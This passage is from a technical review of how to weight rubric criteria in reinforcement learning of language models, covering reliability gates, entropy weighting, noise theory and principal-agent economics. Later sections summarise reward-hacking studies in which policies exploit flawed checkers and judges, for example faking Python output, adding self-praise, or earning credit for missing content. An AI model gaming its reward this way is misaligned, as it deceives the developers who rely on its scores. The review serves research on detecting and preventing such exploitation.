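On average, RAR² scored 3.1 points higher than training without a gate and 1.6 points higher than POW3R. For the larger policy, the differences were 3.7 and 1.9 points. The average gains seem solid, but some of the detailed results are based on little data. For example, more than half of the gain on the Chinese tasks comes from natural science, where the score rose from 21.8 to 32.4 on about 20 test tasks.

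The gate helped much at only one of the three thresholds. At 0.40, it removed less than 2% of criteria and had little effect. At 0.70, it removed 25.76% of the criteria on HealthBench and about 12% on the other two benchmarks, and all five scores fell below those without a gate.

The model's prior assumptions may explain why the threshold matters so much. If all 16 answers pass a criterion on all five verdicts, the data contain almost no information about its reliability, and by a rough calculation the model gives it a probability of about 0.59. A threshold of 0.55 therefore mostly removes criteria with some evidence against them, while 0.70 requires evidence in their favour. With only 16 answers, many useful criteria may not have enough evidence to reach 0.70.

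Removing criteria at random lowered every score, so the gate's benefit does not come simply from having fewer criteria. But the random control was harsher than the gate. It removed the same criteria from a prompt throughout training, so the policy never earned a reward for them on that prompt, while the gate is reapplied to each group of answers. The control may also have removed heavily weighted criteria that the gate protects.

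The gate based on the simple variance estimate is a better comparison, and it achieved about five-sixths of the average gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from judging answers repeatedly and dropping the noisiest criteria, not from the more sophisticated statistics. Using seven verdicts instead of five made almost no difference.

The gate also helped more when the judge was worse. With the judge at low reasoning effort, RAR² beat POW3R by a relative 6.7% on HealthBench and 12.2% on PRBench. Even at high effort, more than 40% of HealthBench criteria were unstable during training, meaning roughly that the judge contradicted itself on over a quarter of the answers for each of those criteria.

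One weakness is that the same model, gpt-oss-120b, was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to suit this judge would score well in both. The researchers therefore had experts do a blind comparison of answers from the small policy trained with and without the gate. The experts preferred the RAR² answer on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the other answer on 9, with 19 ties. On PRBench, RAR² won 79, lost 18 and tied 3.

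This is the best evidence that a reliability gate improves a policy, because it doesn't depend on the judge or the rubric. But the experts did not compare RAR² with POW3R, so the judge's scores are the only evidence of an advantage over POW3R.

A claim that the training signal agrees with experts more than 95% of the time is less convincing. On PRBench, the gate supposedly cut wrong pass-or-fail verdicts from 27.8% of all verdicts to 1.8%. But it removed only about 15% of the verdicts and does not correct those it keeps, so even if every removed verdict had been wrong, errors equal to about 13% of the original total should have remained.

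The experts' own labels also changed depending on which of four judges they were checking, with the share of passes ranging from 36.0 to 38.0% on the same items. They may have seen the judge's decisions before giving their own, which would make the agreement look better than it was.

### ENCORE: weighting by the entropy of ratings

ENCORE is the published version of the entropy method described earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules. They then calculated the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating. The weights are

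weight of a rule = e^(−H/2) / sum of e^(−H/2) over all rules

Suppose one rule gives 90% of answers one rating and 10% another, while a second rule spreads its ratings evenly over five levels. The entropies of their ratings are 0.33 and 1.61, so the first rule gets about 1.9 times the weight of the second.

The method relies on the correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy in picking the answer people preferred. Besides the −0.96 mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues found correlations of −0.84 on a second dataset and −0.93 on the two combined. They interpret high entropy as a sign that the ratings resemble random guessing.

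However, ratings can have high entropy without being guesses. Suppose that under one rule, scored on a six-point scale, every preferred answer gets a 4, 5 or 6, every rejected answer gets a 1, 2 or 3, and all six ratings are equally common. Entropy is then at its maximum, yet the preferred answer always has the higher rating.

Low entropy does not guarantee useful ratings either. A rule that every answer passes has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, even though it can't show which answer is better. The published formula counts a tie as a mistake, so this rule would also have zero accuracy, whereas lower entropy went with higher accuracy among the ten rules. The large weight does no harm as long as the rule adds the same amount to every answer.

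A rule that 2% of answers fail gets almost as much weight. This is reasonable if those answers contain serious breaches, but not if the judge failed them by mistake. Entropy is the same in both cases, but judging the same answers repeatedly would show whether the judge had failed them at random.

The ratings in HelpSteer2 suggest that entropy-based weighting can even favour the least reliable criteria. Across its five attributes, single-rater reliability rises with the standard deviation of the ratings, and coherence is lowest on both. Standard deviation isn't entropy, but coherence ratings cluster near the top of the scale, so their entropy is probably low too. If so, ENCORE would weight coherence more than correctness.

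Li and colleagues also offer a theorem showing that when a system learns the weights from people's preferences, starting near zero, a rule with "maximally entropic" ratings keeps a weight near zero. But they define such a rule as one that does not rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones. The theorem therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that uninformative rules gain little weight, and it assumes that maximally entropic ratings are uninformative.

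Accuracy is also a doubtful standard for judging a single rule. People chose the better answer overall, and a privacy rule can help predict their choice only when the two answers differ on privacy. If they differ in 5% of pairs, the rule will look inaccurate even if it catches every serious breach.

Li and colleagues tested the weights on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Accuracy was 88.5% with the entropy weights, 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with weights from a trained network. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five tests, which uses questions a model should refuse. Accuracy on that test rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

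With a different base model, accuracy was 83.1% with entropy weights and 77.7% with equal weights. The biggest improvement this time was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 68.8%. Random weights also beat equal weights on this model, with 80.6%, so equal weights were a weak baseline.

Part of the benefit may come from evening out the rules' influence. High-entropy ratings often have a large spread, which gives their rule extra influence on the combined reward, and ENCORE's lower weight for such rules partly cancels this. The researchers did not compare ENCORE with simply dividing each rule's ratings by their standard deviation, and they did not train a policy on the rewards.

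Averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy worked less well than weighting all ten, so in this case a gradual adjustment was better than a cutoff.

### Rubric Response Theory: weighting by discrimination

Rubric Response Theory, an item-response method by Yazdani and colleagues, estimates a single quality level for each answer. Each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination. The difficulty is the quality level at which an answer has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination is how sharply that chance rises around that point. A criterion whose verdicts have little to do with overall quality has a discrimination near zero.

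A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The method then finds the quality level that best explains all of an answer's passes and failures, and uses it as the reward. The network updates its predictions from new verdicts as the policy changes.

The simplest version of the model ranks answers by the total discrimination of the criteria they pass, so discrimination works like a weight. The version used in training also accounts for how surprising each verdict is. If answers of a certain quality have a 10% chance of passing a criterion, a pass moves the estimate nine times as far as a failure.

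Discrimination differs from reliability. A program can check an answer's format without error, but the format criterion will have low discrimination if it is unrelated to the other criteria in a medical rubric. Mosier's weights, which maximise a composite's reliability, treat such a criterion in the same way.

The method therefore depends on the criteria sharing one quality. In the researchers' tests, the estimated quality explained 73 to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, so it seems to capture what they have in common fairly well. But they may have little in common. When the researchers split each rubric randomly in half and ranked the same answers by the importance points in each half, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.12 to 0.27, depending on the dataset. Their method raised it to 0.25 to 0.28. Even at 0.27, the two halves would order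 only about 64% of pairs of answers the same way if there were no ties.

In the main experiment, Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on four datasets covering medicine, science and general tasks. On average, it satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than a policy trained on fixed importance weights and 0.8 points more than one trained with POW3R. The gains were the same when the evaluation weighted criteria by their importance points, so ignoring these points in training did not visibly reduce performance on these rubrics. On medicine and science, the policy improved most on criteria that the untrained model often failed.

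These results are less certain than those for RAR² because each method had only one training run. With two other policies, the differences from fixed weights were −0.2 and +0.1 points. The new method did reduce typical answer length with every policy, by 11 to 48%.

It is also unclear whether the discrimination weights caused the improvement. When the researchers predicted one verdict from the others, a standard measure of accuracy was 79.5% with estimated discriminations and 79.4% when all criteria had the same discrimination. No training run isolated the effect of the weights by combining the network's difficulty estimates with equal discriminations. Filtering out judge noise probably contributed little to the improvement, since two verdicts by the same judge on the same item agreed about 95% of the time.

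The noise simulations are more informative about reliability. When the flipped verdicts were concentrated in 30% of the criteria, a version of the method brought the credits 5.1 percentage points closer to the error-free ones than counting passed criteria did. When the flips were spread evenly over all criteria, its credits were 0.8 points further away than those from counting. Test theory would predict this, because changing the weights can only reduce noise if some criteria are noisier than others. The method also did 1.2 points worse than counting when the errors favoured longer answers.

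The method can also save training time, whether or not its weights are better. It can predict which criteria will provide the most information about a group of answers and ask the judge about those first. A policy trained with half the usual number of criteria per prompt scored within 0.1 points of one trained with fixed weights and full judging. Each training step took 24 to 29% less time on medicine and science. The time saved could be used for repeated verdicts on the most important criteria, though the researchers did not try this.

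### No experiment yet with human agreement

RAR² measures whether one judge agrees with itself. POW3R and Rubric Response Theory use a judge's verdicts on different answers, and ENCORE uses the spread of a language model's ratings. None of them weights a criterion by how well people agree on it. A single search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that does this, though one may exist elsewhere.

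Some researchers measure human agreement but use it for other purposes. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five people scored 30 outputs on several criteria. When judging whether outputs stayed within the scope of the request, one person marked one output as below target and another marked 13, mostly because they read the rubric differently. The researchers used the agreement figures to interpret how well an AI judge matched people on each criterion.

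*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Agreement beyond chance was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law. But the experts chose between whole reports, so these figures show how agreement varies by topic but not by criterion.

Other studies calculate criterion weights without measuring human agreement. *Not All Criteria Matter* has a language model compare the importance of every pair of criteria and revise comparisons that contradict each other. This makes the importance weights more consistent but does not show whether anyone can score the criteria consistently. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) finds the weights that best reproduce a ranking of answers. In its experiments, the model being trained both ranked the answers and scored them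 on the criteria, so the weights reflect that model's preferences.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Developers could have several people score a sample of the policy's answers, estimate each criterion's reliability, and train one policy with the importance weights and another with those weights multiplied by reliability. People who did not know which policy wrote which answer would then choose the better answer in each pair. The test would need more than the 100 pairs per benchmark in the RAR² comparison, because the effect could be small. Reliably detecting a policy that wins 55% of the time would take about 800 comparisons.

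## Random and systematic error when a model optimises the reward

Until someone tests reliability weighting in training, experiments with flawed rewards are the best guide to its effects. Test theory gives noisy scores less weight because only a few scores are available to estimate an answer's quality. A policy learns from thousands of scores, so random errors, which average out, matter less in training than in estimation. Systematic errors can matter far more, because they repeat and the policy may learn to exploit them.

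### Why random error does not change the average direction

Suppose an answer's score on each criterion is its true score t plus a random error u that averages zero for every answer. With weights w, the reward is

reward = (w₁t₁ + … + wₖtₖ) + (w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ)

The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and adjusts the model in proportion to the result. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation comes later.) Over many judgments the errors cancel, and the average adjustment for an answer is proportional to

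w₁(t₁ − m₁) + … + wₖ(tₖ − mₖ)

where m is the group's mean true score on a criterion. No reliability appears in this formula. Random error only makes individual steps scatter more widely around the average, since each criterion adds its squared weight times its error variance to the variance of the reward.

Lowering a criterion's weight shrinks its errors and the true differences between answers by the same factor. In the running example, advice has 2.3 times the weight of format. Multiplying each weight by its criterion's reliability makes the two almost equal, so training would on average push the policy about as hard towards better format as towards better advice. More data would not correct this, because extra samples only reduce the scatter around the average direction, and multiplying the importance weights by reliability shifts that direction away from the intended one.

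Pass-or-fail criteria need more care, because a judge can only err downwards on a good answer and upwards on a bad one. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of bad answers and wrongly fails 20% of good ones, their true scores are 0.2 and 0.8. The difference between them is 0.6 instead of 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, that this difference is

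J = 1 − rate of false passes − rate of false fails

Subtracting the group mean removes any general leniency, and J multiplies what is left. Random mistakes on a pass-or-fail criterion therefore already reduce its influence on the policy.

Suppose a program checks format without error and a judge with these error rates checks advice. The pull of advice falls from 0.7 to 0.42, against 0.3 for format. If half the answers contain sound advice, a single verdict has a reliability of 0.36, and multiplying the weight of advice by that reliability would cut its pull further, to 0.15, half that of format. To keep the intended direction, the developer would have to raise the weight of advice by dividing it by 0.6, whereas reliability weighting lowers it.

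### When the argument holds

The argument requires errors that do not depend on what the policy does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among equally correct answers, it is unrelated to the question and the answer. They call it systematic if it depends on some property of the question or answer, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors, for example by using the keyword, but not random ones.

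Training also needs enough samples for the errors to cancel, and the algorithm must not distort the rewards when it rescales them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which noise increases. In the running example, noise raises the standard deviation of the composite from 0.76 to 1.15, so each step is about a third shorter. A higher learning rate can make up for that. A harder problem is that the errors in a group affect both the rewards and the standard deviation they are divided by, so two kinds of noise that give the same average reward can produce different average credits.

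Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured this effect in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained a model on short Python problems with three tests each and flipped 10% of the test results, drawing new flips each time a problem came up again. When they flipped all the results in a group together, the best validation score fell only from 0.900 to 0.891. This reverses every credit in 10% of the groups, so the average credit keeps its direction and is 80% as large. When they flipped each result independently, which distorts the comparisons between answers, the score fell to 0.854, though they ran this version only twice.

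### How much random error training can tolerate

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold at J = 0 for rewards that mark each answer as right or wrong. If J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks during training. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same threshold. The theory also predicts that, as long as J is positive, noise changes only how fast the policy learns, not where it ends up.

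Real training runs stop before they reach that end point, so noise usually lowers performance. In these experiments, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 without noise. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

With random flips in both directions, J reaches zero when half the rewards are wrong, but performance can break down earlier:

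- For whole-group flips, Plesner and colleagues found average losses of at most about 1 point up to 20% noise and 2 points at 30%, with a large drop from 40%. At 20%, the uncertainty still allows a loss of almost 3 points.
- Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. It learned nothing at 50%.
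- A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30% in the same study, even though J was still 0.4.

Many training methods also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the policy settles closer to the start, and longer training does not correct this. One study in the survey used such a penalty and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although another unusual setting seems to explain part of the losses.

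There is therefore no universal noise level that training can tolerate. Most of these experiments corrupted the whole reward, so they do not show what happens when one criterion is much noisier than the rest.

### When noise is a reason to lower a weight

Random error matters when there are few samples. A judge may score a criterion written for a single prompt on only 16 answers in each pass through the data. Since the policy receives only the total reward, errors on that criterion also make the credit for everything else less accurate. Lowering the criterion's weight reduces this random error but pushes the policy in a somewhat wrong direction, which can be a good trade in a short training run.

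The benefit can be small, as a rough calculation shows. If a training step makes answers more likely in proportion to their credit, the gain on the target composite from the first step is proportional to the reward's correlation with that composite. The correlation was 0.66 with importance weights and 0.69 with importance times reliability, so including reliability would increase the gain per step by about 4% at the same learning rate. A developer could get the same speed from importance weights alone by raising the learning rate slightly, unless the extra scatter made training unstable.

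*RAR^2* drops criteria when a judge's repeated verdicts are too noisy, and its results fit this account. The method raised the average score, and in eight of ten comparisons it had the smallest variation between training runs, as one would expect if it mainly removes noise.

Noise is a stronger reason to change the weights when a developer uses the scores to pick one answer. If the developer picks the top-scoring answer out of 16, part of its score is probably due to lucky errors, and no later judgment corrects the choice. Suppose the true scores for format and advice correlate at 0.5 and all scores are normally distributed. With importance weights, the chosen answer would on average be 1.27 standard deviations better than a typical answer on the target composite. The weights fitted to the correlated scores would raise this to 1.43, and perfect scores would give 1.77. Picking one answer is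 an estimation problem, so the weights from test theory are the right ones, as long as the developer does not then train the policy on the chosen answers.

### The running example in training

A simple model shows how the same weights could perform in training. Suppose the policy puts effort into each criterion in proportion to its weight, and each true score rises by the effort put into that criterion. Total effort is the sum of the squared efforts, so each further improvement in one criterion adds more to the total than the last. The developer's gain is 0.3 times the improvement in format plus 0.7 times the improvement in advice.

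For the same total effort, this is the gain from each set of weights as a share of the gain from importance weights:

| Weights | Format | Advice | Share of gain if the two improve separately | Share of gain if improving one also improves the other by half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Importance × reliability | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Fitted to correlated scores | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
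| Format only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

For importance times reliability, the first share is (0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.28) / (√(0.27² + 0.28²) × √(0.3² + 0.7²)), which is 0.277 / 0.296, or 0.94. The model is only an illustration, because it leaves out noise and assumes that both criteria are equally easy to improve. If total effort were the plain sum of the efforts, the three lower shares in that column would be 0.87, 0.75 and 0.52, in the same order.

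The fitted weights were the best for estimating quality, but they do worse in training because they use good formatting as a sign of sound advice. A policy can learn to format its answers well without giving sounder advice, and formatting then no longer indicates sound advice. If it still did, the fitted weights would lose only 7% of the gain instead of 23%.

Multiplying by reliability reduces the gain only slightly in this example, because advice keeps slightly more than half of the total weight. Dropping advice, as a strict reliability gate would, removes most of the gain in training, as it did in estimation.

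### Errors that the policy learns to exploit

Researchers knew before rubric-based training became common that optimising an imperfect measure can eventually make the real result worse. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this "over-optimisation" in a synthetic setting. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its preferences. As a policy optimised one of these learned rewards, its score from the gold model rose and then fell. Recent experiments have found the same pattern with rubrics and begun to show which errors cause it.

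Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write imitation Python code with made-up results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The outcome depended on how often the policy already used the rewarded pattern and whether it tended to appear in good or bad answers.

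The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results. Systematic false fails usually did less harm than false passes. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

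Judges of open-ended answers can cause similar problems. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. They added a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. A policy trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the untrained model (42.8) and a policy trained without the bonus (47.4).

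The policy found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature was more common among good answers early in training. This is a risk for the fitted weights in the running example, because a feature's correlation with quality makes it useful for estimation but also means that training reinforces it from the start.

A lower weight reduces the reward for exploiting a criterion, but perhaps only for a while. When all answers in a group tie on the other criteria, any differences in reward come from the exploitable one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the low weight. Only removing the criterion or correcting its scores fully removes the incentive.

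### Credit without evidence

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), shows most clearly how a weak judge's mistakes accumulate. At each stage of training, three stronger judges checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. For medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three rejected grew from 39 to 65% during training with the weak training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21% with a stronger one. Both training judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion or inferring a statement that the answer never made.

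*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tests whether credit depends on the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and the rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives credit anyway.

The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and used a language model to delete everything that a criterion required, leaving the general statements. Of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, one judge still gave credit in 82.0%, and a newer judge did so in 69.8%. When the researchers deleted only general statements, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The judges therefore responded to the missing content, but far too rarely. In training with these judges, the reward rose while the scores from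 three stronger judges fell.

Reliability weighting would not catch this kind of error, because a judge can pass an answer every time, whether or not it contains the required content. In GRPO, a single unearned pass can turn an answer's credit from negative to positive.

Fan and Yoon addressed this by having the judge separately rate whether a criterion is satisfied, whether the answer contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and counting only the lowest rating. Their full method, which also revises the rubric during training, raised accuracy on a set of biomedical questions by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The evidence checks account for only part of the improvement, since removing them lowered the scores on two other benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.6 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

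Unearned credit can also arise when every verdict is reasonable. For instance, a judge may correctly note that an answer uses evidence even though the facts it cites are wrong. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce credit for a criterion when the answer probably fails another criterion on which it depends. For one model, this raised the score on 500 HealthBench conversations from 56.7 to 62.9. Removing the dependent credit entirely whenever the prerequisite failed gave 54.6, worse than the plain weighted sum. The gradual reduction applies only to answers that fail the prerequisite, whereas lowering the criterion's weight would also penalise answers that earned the credit.

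### Does low reliability predict exploitation?

A criterion can be unreliable and exploitable for the same reason. If it is vague, judges may apply it inconsistently, and answers may be able to meet its wording but not its purpose. In that case, giving unreliable criteria less weight would offer some protection against exploitation. But a criterion can also be exploitable because every judge applies the same mistaken rule.

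Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in *PReMISE*. They compared rubrics from six methods, including their own, on four collections of human preferences. A language model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and another model checked whether the high-scoring ones really did so. These are the average results:

| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | One judge changes its preference when run again | Successful exploits |
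|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 28% | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 38% | 52% |
| PReMISE | 0.53 | 26% | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 26% | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 35% | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 14% | 30% |

Across the six rubrics, higher agreement between judges went with slightly more exploits (a correlation of about +0.4). The two rubrics with the highest agreement had very different exploit rates, and the rubric with the lowest agreement had the fewest exploits.

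A judge's consistency with itself was a better sign of how easily a rubric could be exploited. Rubrics with less stable verdicts tended to be easier to exploit, with a correlation of about +0.7 between changed preferences and exploits. Six rubrics are too few to establish either relationship, and Auto-Rubric strongly influences both. Its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, which may explain why it was both stable and hard to exploit.

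A repair experiment in the same study is better evidence that agreement and exploitability are separate. Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria and cut successful exploits from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha barely changed (from 0.531 to 0.519). The exact rates are uncertain, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of a sample of the exploits identified by the checking model. The attacks also came from a model that could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover exploits by trial and error.

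*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) includes a small test of whether the same exploits work on different judges. It kept the rubric and the adversarial answer fixed and switched between three judges from the same company. In all 60 cases, the conclusion about whether the answer had exploited the rubric stayed the same. But only ten of the answers violated the rubric's intent, so the test could easily have missed differences between the judges.

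Reliability estimates can therefore help to find noisy criteria, but they cannot replace trying to fool the judge. Fan and Yoon did this by deleting required content, which tests for an error that repeated scoring of the same answer cannot reveal.

### Adding noise to prevent exploitation

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that adding random variation to a reward reduced exploitation. At each training step, they removed a random selection of each rubric's criteria from the reward, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. If random and systematic error differed only in degree, this added variation should have made exploitation worse.

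They first showed how exploitation develops without this change. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge score it every 20 steps on a different set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

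Dropout, which removed about half of the criteria at each step, slowed the decline. Late in training, the stronger judge's score averaged 30.1% on medicine, against 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on science, against 50.4%. Peak scores on medicine were similar with and without dropout, so the main benefit there was a smaller decline afterwards. Dropout also improved most smaller policies, but removing 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than no dropout. Each setting had only one training run.

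The algebra resembles that for random error. If each criterion has a probability f of removal, then before GRPO's rescaling the average credit is 1 − f times the credit from the full rubric, so its direction does not change. Dropout only adds scatter, and it adds most to answers whose lead comes from a single criterion. When f is one half, the standard deviation of an answer's credit equals the average credit if the answer leads its group on one criterion, but is only about a third of the average if the same lead comes from ten equal criteria. The reward is therefore more erratic for a shortcut that satisfies one criterion than for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

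Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differ. It had done better than fixed weights in most of its designers' comparisons, but here its late score was 27.0%, the lowest of any medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy. Its peak of 31.0% was almost the same as with fixed weights, so it fell behind only later in training. They suspect that it concentrated the reward on criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. Reliability weighting could have the same effect if the judge's most consistent verdicts include consistent mistakes, but they did not test it.

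## The objection that hard-to-judge criteria matter most

Even if the scores contain no consistent mistakes, giving a criterion less weight may lead the policy to neglect the quality behind it. A method that favours agreement could then produce tidy answers with poor advice. This objection combines four claims:

1. The criteria that people judge least consistently tend to be the important ones.
2. Reliability weighting lowers the pressure on the policy to do well on them.
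3. A policy gives up a quality that earns little or no reward when this helps it score elsewhere.
4. Nothing else in the reward protects that quality.

The objection needs all four, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Are important criteria harder to judge?

Some studies suggest that judges agree less about deeper qualities. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors independently graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria and agreed least on those about motivation, approach and methodology, which are the substance of a proposal. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), AI judges scored 26 answers on four criteria. They agreed most on the most concretely defined criterion and hardly at all on the most holistic one. But one judge gave one of the two systems nearly 10 out of 10 on every criterion, so a lack of spread in the scores may explain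 part of the low agreement.

A broad criterion is not necessarily important, though. Rao and Callison-Burch compared agreement with importance, using 2,793 pairs of verdicts by two AI judges on the work of three research agents. The judges agreed least on the least important criteria. Kappa was 0.477 for "nice-to-have" criteria (weight 1), 0.566 for criteria with a weight of 2, and 0.532 for core criteria (weight 3).

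The judges agreed most about the weakest agent (0.654), where both noticed the same failures, and least about the best one (0.398), especially on core criteria (0.314). This supports the objection, because if agreement also falls as a policy improves during training, core criteria could lose reliability and therefore weight.

*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, found no sign that deeper items are harder to judge. Four trained military planners graded 190 verdicts, and the researchers compared an AI judge with the planners' majority. Agreement was about the same on all three tiers of items (kappa 0.53, 0.56 and 0.51), including items that require inference. The comparison leaves out 26 items on which the planners split evenly, which may have been the hardest to judge. Agreement was lower on negatively worded items, where a pass means the answer contains the mistake, so confusing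 wording can make even a simple criterion unreliable.

In the examples from earlier sections, the more important criteria were sometimes harder to judge and sometimes easier. Raters of German medical students' answers agreed about complications but not about the most likely diagnosis, and HealthBench physicians disagreed more about emergency referrals than about hedging. In HelpSteer2, however, raters agreed more about correctness than about coherence. The link between importance and difficulty is too uncertain to assume for a new rubric, so a developer has to check it for each criterion.

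### How much pressure a criterion loses

Multiplying weights by reliability reduces a noisy criterion's share of the total only if its reliability is below the rubric's average reliability, weighted by importance. In the running example, this average is 0.55 (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4), so sound advice, with a reliability of 0.4, drops from 70% of the weight to 51%. With the kappas from Rao and Callison-Burch, a core criterion's weight instead rises from 3 times that of a minor one to 3.3 times.

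The harm grows as reliability falls. In the simple effort model from the previous section, multiplying by reliability preserves 94% of the gain from importance weights when the reliability of advice is 0.4. This falls to 77% at a reliability of 0.2 and 61% at 0.1. A gate that removes the criterion preserves only 39%.

Long rubrics can make the problem worse because minor criteria add up. *Not All Criteria Matter* illustrates this with equal weights: an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Importance weights can prevent this, but reliability weights can bring it back. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.4, and three optional criteria with weights of 0.3 and reliabilities of 0.9. These are the scores of two answers:

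| Answer meets | Importance weights | Importance × reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the essential criterion | 53% | 33% |
| Only the three optional criteria | 47% | 67% |

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers a way to detect this danger. Its "failure score retention" is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion. In the example, it rises from 47% to 67%.

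### Workers with several tasks

The claim that a policy will neglect what earns no reward resembles a well-known result in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who pays a worker for several tasks but can measure some better than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by test results. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but not creative thinking, so teachers may neglect it to raise scores.

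In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task and dislikes uncertain pay. Pay rises in a straight line with the measured results, which contain random error. If tests do not measure thinking skills at all, the best pay rate for test results is

(b₁ − k × b₂) / (1 + a × e × s)

Here b₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, b₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills, and k is the amount of effort on thinking skills displaced by each extra unit of effort on basic skills. In the denominator, a is the teacher's aversion to risk, e is the error variance of the test results, and s is larger when the teacher responds less to pay.

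The numerator accounts for the neglect argument. Suppose effort on format is worth 0.3 and effort on sound advice 0.7, but the employer can pay only for format. The best pay rate falls to zero once each unit of effort on format displaces 0.43 units of effort on advice. With more displacement, paying for format does more harm than good. If work on format made work on advice easier, k would be negative and the employer should pay more for format.

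Another example is a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if the builder takes no care, that the builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, and that the builder will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for speed would then draw all attention away from care, so a fixed wage is best.

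Criteria can compete even though a policy does not get tired, because answer length and the number of training steps are limited. Like a teacher who encourages creative thinking without a bonus, a policy may also start with good qualities that no criterion rewards, and it can lose them in training.

### Precision and aversion to risk

Research on incentives also seems to support reliability weighting. In 1989, the accounting researchers Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar asked how an employer should combine several measures of a worker's effort. If the errors are independent, the best weight on each measure is proportional to its sensitivity (how much it responds to effort) times its precision (one divided by its error variance). If format and advice scores were equally sensitive to the same effort, the error variances in the running example would give format about 14 times the weight of advice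 (1.5 / 0.11).

This rule includes precision because the worker dislikes random swings in pay, and the employer has to offer a higher wage to make up for them. It leaves out importance because the worker chooses only how hard to work, not what to work on.

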